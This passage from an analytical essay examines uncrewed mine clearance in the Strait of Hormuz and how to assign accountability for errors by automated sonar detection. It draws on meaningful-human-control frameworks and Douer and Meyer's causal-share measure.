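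Checking and clearing what the sonars found may have taken longer than the search. Scott Truver, a maritime security expert, told NPR that a single mine can take hours to clear. For illustration, suppose the sonars marked 80 mines and 800 harmless objects, and a dive team spent three hours on each. The 880 contacts would take 2,640 hours, or about 83 nights for four teams working eight hours a night. On those figures, a detector that halved the false alarms would save far more time than one that searched twice as fast.

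The war also slowed all the teams. The wargame assumed little opposition, but American and Iranian forces exchanged strikes in and around the strait during the clearance, and the teams worked mostly in the dark. The size of the American force and the date its drones started searching are not public. The 20 weeks don't refute Clark's estimate, because its main condition didn't hold, but they show that a planner who quoted the estimate without that condition could be badly wrong.

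### What Hormuz can say about the replacement condition

Uncrewed craft did most of the detection at Hormuz, but divers still did some of the most dangerous work, handling at least part of the identification and neutralisation. It is unclear from the published accounts whether people or software judged the sonar images. If people did, the Navy moved its operators out of danger without replacing their judgement, and the clearance provides no evidence of how well software can do this.

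The arrangement may have put a few people closer to the mines than the old ships did. Those ships could lay a charge with a remotely controlled vehicle, whereas a diver who attaches one by hand is within reach of the mine. The total danger may still have fallen, because an inflatable boat puts far fewer people at risk than a ship does and is less likely to set off a mine meant for a tanker. Determining whether it fell would require the number of dives, which is not public.

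Using divers also makes false alarms more dangerous, because at Hormuz a rock that looked like a mine could send people into the water at night in a war zone. This favours a stricter threshold than if a robot inspected every contact. A better inspection robot would therefore let the search find more mines with the same sonar and operators.

To apply the replacement condition, we need detection rates for both the machine and a crewed ship, and we have neither from Hormuz. Even an official count of the mines removed wouldn't give us a detection rate without the total number laid. Removing 60 mines would mean a detection rate of 75% if there were 80, but only 60% if there were 100. If Iran laid far fewer mines than people feared, a poor search could have ended with the same announcement as an excellent one.

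There was also no crewed search for comparison, because the Avengers stayed away. Wills argues that they could not have survived in the Gulf early in the war, which suggests that the alternative at that stage was no search at all. That makes the case for uncrewed craft stronger than a comparison of detection rates would. A machine that finds half the mines is more useful than a ship that can't enter the strait, provided that nobody then tells merchant captains the strait is clear.

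The case is evidence that a navy can use uncrewed craft, followed by small teams, to search a contested strait for months and report no casualties of its own. It doesn't show whether the United States was right to retire the Avengers, because the ships that replaced them apparently didn't do the work, and the Avengers might have stayed away too.

Outsiders would learn much more from an independent survey of the lanes. Iran and Oman were discussing a joint mine-clearing project in August, and a different team with different sonars could find mines that the Americans had missed. Mines that Iran laid later would complicate the result, but heavy barnacle growth on a mine might help show that it had been there all summer. The Navy could also release the number of contacts its divers inspected and the share that were mines, which would give the precision of the search but not its detection rate.

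The US Navy apparently still wants technology to take over the divers' part of the job. On 29 May, during the clearance, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit launched a competition for technology that could destroy mines from a safe distance. In October, Ceder (2026) reported in *Navy selects 3 companies to develop mine countermeasure technology* that BeeX, BlackSea Technologies and Vatn Systems had won the competition, which took less than four months and included tests on the water.

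## Deciding who answers for the machine's errors

If a search misses a mine and a ferry hits it, investigators will ask who is accountable, meaning who must answer for the outcome morally or legally. The detection program may have carried heavy responsibility in the 2002 sense, but nobody can cross-examine a program, discipline it or make it pay compensation. In *Meaningful human control*, Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021) accept that machines can have abilities and authority but hold that only humans can be accountable in this way. In practice, accountability falls on particular people and the institutions they run.

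A task can be balanced in performance but badly unbalanced in responsibility, or the reverse. Suppose a vehicle's software finds enough mines for the traffic that will follow, which satisfies the balance principle, but the navy's rules make the analyst who approves the results answer for every missed mine, including mines that no one was shown. In the reverse case, a commander reads the test results, signs for the risk and sends a vehicle with poor software into a busy port. The commander is clearly accountable, but the software isn't good enough for the job.

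### Matching accountability to ability and authority

In 2012 the engineer Frank Flemisch and several co-authors described cooperation between people and machines in terms of ability, authority, control and responsibility. By "responsibility" they mean both the duty someone is given beforehand and the blame afterwards, so the term is close to accountability. *Holistic Bow-Tie Model of Meaningful Human Control over Effective Systems* (Flemisch, Baltzer and colleagues, 2024) extends the model.

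Ability includes the time, tools and information that a task needs as well as skill. Authority is what someone may do. Control means influencing events strongly enough to keep them going the way one wants, which takes both ability and authority. The model requires these to be consistent:

$$\text{accountability} \le \text{authority} \le \text{ability}$$

People should answer only for the parts of a job they have the authority to control, and they should have that authority only over parts they are able to control. Whoever exercises more of the control should carry more of the accountability. A sonar analyst's job can break these rules in several ways.

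| Mismatch | Example | Possible repair |
|---|---|---|
| Authority exceeds ability | The analyst may dismiss any contact but has two seconds to look at each picture | Allow more time, or send doubtful contacts to someone else |
| Accountability exceeds authority | The analyst must answer for mines left in the channel but can't order a second pass | Let the analyst order one, or hold the person who can order it accountable |
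| Accountability exceeds ability | The analyst must answer for mines that never appeared on the screen | Hold the people who approved the vehicle for this search accountable |
| Control without accountability | A channel opens because the software gave no alarm, and nobody has agreed to answer for the result | Name someone before the search |
| Ability exceeds authority | The analyst sees that the sonar recorded nothing in half the channel but can't stop the navy declaring it open | Give the analyst that power |

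Leaving some of an analyst's ability unused doesn't break the inequality, but it wastes knowledge the navy could use. The more serious danger is what Flemisch and colleagues, borrowing from M. C. Elish, call a "moral crumple zone". The nearest human takes the blame for a system they had too little ability to control, much as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash.

People can also be wrong about who has control. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues give the example of a driver who believes the car is in charge while the car's software treats the driver as in charge. In a mine search, an analyst might assume that the software checks whether the vehicle covered the whole channel, while the software's designers assumed that the analyst would. The coverage would then go unchecked, even though both the analyst and the software had the ability and authority to check it.

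The inequality looks more exact than it is, because accountability has no unit. Expected cost can put a detector's ability and responsibility on one scale, but it can't determine how much blame an analyst deserves. Researchers can, however, measure how much an analyst's decisions affect the result.

### How much of the outcome comes from the human

In *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, Douer and Meyer (2018) propose a measure of the average share of the outcome that comes from the human rather than the machine. They call this share responsibility, but "causal share" is a safer name because the measure involves neither the costs of errors nor the duty to answer for them.

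The measure uses entropy, which expresses uncertainty in bits. For a yes-or-no decision in which "yes" has probability *p*, the entropy is

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

This is 1 bit when both answers are equally likely and zero when the answer is certain. The calculation has three steps:

1. Work out the uncertainty about the human's decision, *X*, before anyone knows what the machine decided. This is *H*(*X*).
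2. Work out the uncertainty that remains once the machine's verdict, *Y*, is known, averaged over its possible verdicts. This is *H*(*X*|*Y*).
3. Divide the second figure by the first.

$$\text{causal share} = \frac{H(X\mid Y)}{H(X)}$$

Suppose software marks 40 of 100 contacts, and an analyst then decides which contacts to report. A deferential analyst reports 38 of the marked contacts and 2 of the others, or 40 in all. Before we know whether a contact is marked, the uncertainty about whether the analyst will report it is *H*(0.40), or 0.97 bits. The analyst reports 95% of marked contacts, which leaves 0.29 bits of uncertainty, and about 3% of unmarked ones, which leaves 0.21 bits. The weighted average is 0.24 bits, and dividing by 0.97 gives the analyst a causal share of 25%.

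| Analyst | Marked contacts reported | Unmarked contacts reported | Uncertainty before the verdict | Uncertainty after it | Causal share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the software | 40 of 40 | 0 of 60 | 0.97 bits | 0 bits | 0% |
| Deferential | 38 of 40 | 2 of 60 | 0.97 bits | 0.24 bits | 25% |
| Independent | 30 of 40 | 10 of 60 | 0.97 bits | 0.71 bits | 74% |
| Ignores the software | 16 of 40 | 24 of 60 | 0.97 bits | 0.97 bits | 100% |

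This table doesn't show which analyst finds the most mines. Causal share measures an analyst's independence from the machine, and an analyst who tossed a coin for every contact would have a share of 100%, so a high share isn't a merit in itself.

Douer and Meyer predict the share from ability by assuming a rational human who knows how good the machine is, has the same goals as its designers and has separate evidence. Under these assumptions, the share depends mainly on the ratio between the human's and the machine's sensitivities.

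| Machine's d′ compared with the human's | Human's causal share |
|---|---|
| Less than a third | Nearly 100% |
| Equal, both low | 60–80% |
| Equal, both high | 40–60% |
| More than twice | Below 20% |
| More than three times | Close to 0% |

When both detectors are poor, the machine's verdict is hardly worth having, so the human relies mostly on their own judgement.

A difference in thresholds can change this result. When the machine is three times as sensitive as the human, the human's share is below 10% if their thresholds are similar, but 40–50% if the thresholds differ by more than a factor of ten (measured as slopes of the ROC curve). The share rises because a verdict that reflects someone else's priorities is less useful, even from a better detector.

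Suppose that in the invented bay, with its original costs and share of mines, the software has a d′ of 3 and the analyst a d′ of 1. At its lowest-cost threshold, the software marks 96% of the mines and 10% of the harmless objects. A rational analyst should then approve more than 99% of the marked contacts and add only about one in 500 of the others. By the same method, the analyst's causal share is about 5%. If the navy sets the software to act as a filter, with a slope of 0.04, the share rises to about 17%.

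Even these low figures are probably too high for a real analyst. Two detectors can plausibly have separate evidence when one uses light and the other radar, but an analyst usually judges the same sonar image as the software, or a small piece of it.

### What people did, and what they felt

Real people aren't perfectly rational, so Douer and Meyer tested the predictions on 60 students in Tel Aviv (*Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, 2019). The students played quality inspectors, judging from the length of a rectangle whether an item was defective. Defective items tended to be longer, but the lengths overlapped, and the researchers set each student's d′ by changing the overlap. A red or green light showed a machine's verdict. Each student worked with a poor machine and a good one.

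| Person's d′ | Machine's d′ | Predicted causal share | Measured causal share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3 | 1 | 87% | 85% |
| 1 | 1 | 69% | 77% |
| 2.3 | 2.3 | 47% | 60% |
| 1 | 2.3 | 12% | 46% |

The predictions were fairly good except when weak inspectors worked with a strong machine. Those students overrated themselves and overruled the machine far too often. Their combined d′ was about 2.0, whereas the machine alone had 2.3, so they would have done better by always copying its light. If a navy insists on a substantial human role, its operators could overrule the machine in the same way and find fewer mines.

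In a second experiment, 30 weak inspectors used two machines, both with a d′ of 2.3. When the machine's threshold suited the inspectors' own payoffs, their measured share was 43%, compared with a predicted 12%. The other machine had a very low threshold, so it caught nearly every defect but also marked 65% of the good items as defective. With that machine, the inspectors' measured share was 85%, compared with a predicted 73%. This supports the claim that people rely more on their own judgement when the machine's threshold doesn't match their payoffs.

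The students also rated their own contribution on a seven-point scale. Across both experiments, the groups that contributed more also rated their contribution higher. The weak inspectors' average rating fell from 4.3 with the poor machine to 2.5 with the good one. Their ratings depended more on how good they thought the machine was than on their actual contribution.

Another question was whether a human using the machine "remains responsible" for the classification. For the good machine, the weak inspectors' answers averaged 4.3, well above the 2.5 they gave their own contribution. Douer and Meyer rescaled the two sets of answers and found the same pattern in both, so they concluded that people judge others much as they judge themselves. The raw gap is hard to interpret because the two questions were worded differently. Some students may have thought a person could contribute little and still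 have to answer for the result.

The participants were students doing a simple task, with 40% of the items defective and immediate feedback after each decision. A sonar analyst may never learn that a dismissed contact was a mine. Without that feedback, the analyst's sense of their own influence could be much less accurate.

### The analyst who must approve

Suppose a vehicle sends an analyst pictures of the contacts its software has marked, and no contact counts as a mine until the analyst approves it. The analyst has the final say only on the contacts the vehicle sends. If the channel holds 100 mines, the vehicle marks 80 of them and the analyst approves 95% of those, the search misses 24. The vehicle never sent 20 of these, and the analyst wrongly rejected the other four.

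An analyst who can only approve or reject the vehicle's contacts can help only by removing false alarms. They can't find a mine that the vehicle missed, and they may reject one that it found. Blaming the analyst for all 24 misses would therefore hold them accountable for more than they are able to prevent. It would also encourage them to approve every contact, since only a rejection can bring blame for a miss, and their review would then have no effect on the search.

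Douer and Meyer warn that rules requiring a human "in the loop" can have this result. They also found no difference in their model between requiring the human to act to approve a decision and requiring them to act to stop it, because the human weighs the same information either way. But the model leaves out time pressure, and an analyst with two seconds per picture may well let a decision stand that they wouldn't have approved.

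A navy can fix the mismatch by giving the analyst information the software lacks, such as the complete sonar image, a camera picture or an older survey of the same seabed. This raises the analyst's causal share by improving the search rather than by making the machine less useful. If the navy can't provide such information, it would be more honest to drop the approval step and place accountability elsewhere.

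### Answering through earlier choices

It is natural to look for a responsible person earlier in the chain of decisions. "Meaningful human control", a term from the debate about autonomous weapons, means that people keep enough control over such systems to remain morally answerable for what the systems do. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) gives two conditions for it. The *tracking* condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it. The *tracing* condition requires that the outcome can be traced back to at least one person in the chain of design and operation.

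Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues turn these conditions into four properties that engineers can work on:

- People define in advance the situations in which the system may operate, on moral as well as technical grounds.
- People and machines have compatible pictures of the task and of each other's limits.
- A person's accountability is commensurate with their ability and authority to control the system.
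- The machine's actions have explicit links to decisions by people who knew they would have to answer for them.

The third property is essentially the 2012 rule. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues apply it to a manager who has the final say over hiring but only approves what the software recommends. An analyst who clicks through a vehicle's contacts is in much the same position.

Under the tracing condition, a person can be accountable for an event they could no longer prevent when it happened. Flemisch and colleagues give the example of a drunk driver, who may be unable to avoid a crash but is still to blame because they chose to drink before driving. Similarly, a commander may send a vehicle whose software works only on sand into a harbour full of ripples, and be asleep when it misses a mine. A designer may know that the software overlooks small mines and leave this out of the manual. Both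 had more influence over the miss than the analyst who saw only what the vehicle sent.

Accounts of military control often neglect people other than the operator. Calvert (2025), in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, notes that one recent framework for autonomous weapons concentrates on the operator, although many others can influence the weapon. He also describes "boxed autonomy", in which a person confines the system to set limits. A minehunting vehicle, for example, might be confined to flat seabed in a channel that no passenger ship will use before a second search. The person who chooses that area is then answerable for the choice.

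The person named as responsible for a decision also needs to have understood what they were deciding. The designer may know how often the software fails on ripples, and the commander may know that a ferry sails at noon, but if neither knows both facts, perhaps nobody understood the risk. For example, the certification of the American minehunting ships is easy to trace to the Secretary of the Navy, but it went ahead without the test data it needed.

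Researchers can look for such gaps by interviewing the people involved. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a guide to AI programs that write software, cites a study that applied the tracking and tracing conditions to interviews with 103 Tesla users. The interviews revealed gaps between what drivers expected and what happened, but the method didn't produce a compliance score. A navy could interview its analysts, commanders and suppliers in the same way before an accident.

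### Why causal share isn't blame

One objection to measuring causal share is that causing something is different from being to blame for it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven point out that a person can make a substantial causal contribution without being in a position to understand what the system can really do. Some kinds of legal liability require only fairly simple causal control, but criminal liability usually also requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity, none of which the causal share measures.

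The objection also applies in the other direction, because a low average share does not excuse an individual decision. An analyst with a share of 5% over a whole search might reject a clear picture of a mine while watching a film.

Douer and Meyer largely accept this. Their figures are averages over many possible situations, meant for comparing designs in advance, and they leave judgements about a single past event to future work. They say they describe human involvement and don't prescribe it. This is a good reply for design but a weaker one for the courtroom, where they suggest the measures might also help by exposing cases in which the law blames someone who contributed little. A low share can show that a job was badly designed, but the person doing it may still have been careless.

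They describe another model, by Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern, that does deal with single events. It gives each person a score of

$$\frac{1}{N+1}$$

where *N* is the smallest number of other changes needed before that person's action would have made the difference. Suppose a navy reports a contact only if two analysts both approve it. If one approves a mine and the other rejects it, the one who rejected it scores 1. If both reject it, each scores ½, because one analyst's approval would have mattered only if the other had approved too. This is closer to what an inquiry needs, but it still leaves out what the analysts knew and how long they had to look.

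### What to record before deployment

An inquiry can consider those things only if somebody wrote them down. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues want developers and users to log every relevant decision about design, use and policy. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) adds that the record can protect people as well as expose them, because accountability is clearer when they can prove they met their reasonable duties of control. For an analyst, that means keeping the pictures as they appeared on screen and recording how much time was available for each. For a minehunting machine, three decisions are the most important to log.

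The navy should record who sets the threshold and what costs and share of mines that person assumed. Without those assumptions, an inquiry can't tell a careless choice from a reasonable one that turned out badly. If the supplier chose the setting and nobody in the navy reviewed it, the record should show that. A software update should require a new signature.

Somebody must also accept the residual risk. That person needs the authority to keep the channel closed, since otherwise they are only being told about the risk. They should sign for a particular risk estimate, including an allowance for mines the sonar can't detect, and for particular traffic. A signature for two supply ships with volunteer crews shouldn't also cover a ferry the next morning.

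Finally, the navy should decide who may switch off the machine, and on what evidence. In the earlier example, the machine helped its operator only while it marked at least 69% of the mines. If tests with simulated mines show that its detection rate has fallen below that, the analyst on watch should be able to switch it off without asking permission. The analyst may still hesitate if a convoy is waiting and switching off the machine would stop the search. So the navy should decide beforehand who takes over the search and who tells the convoy to wait.
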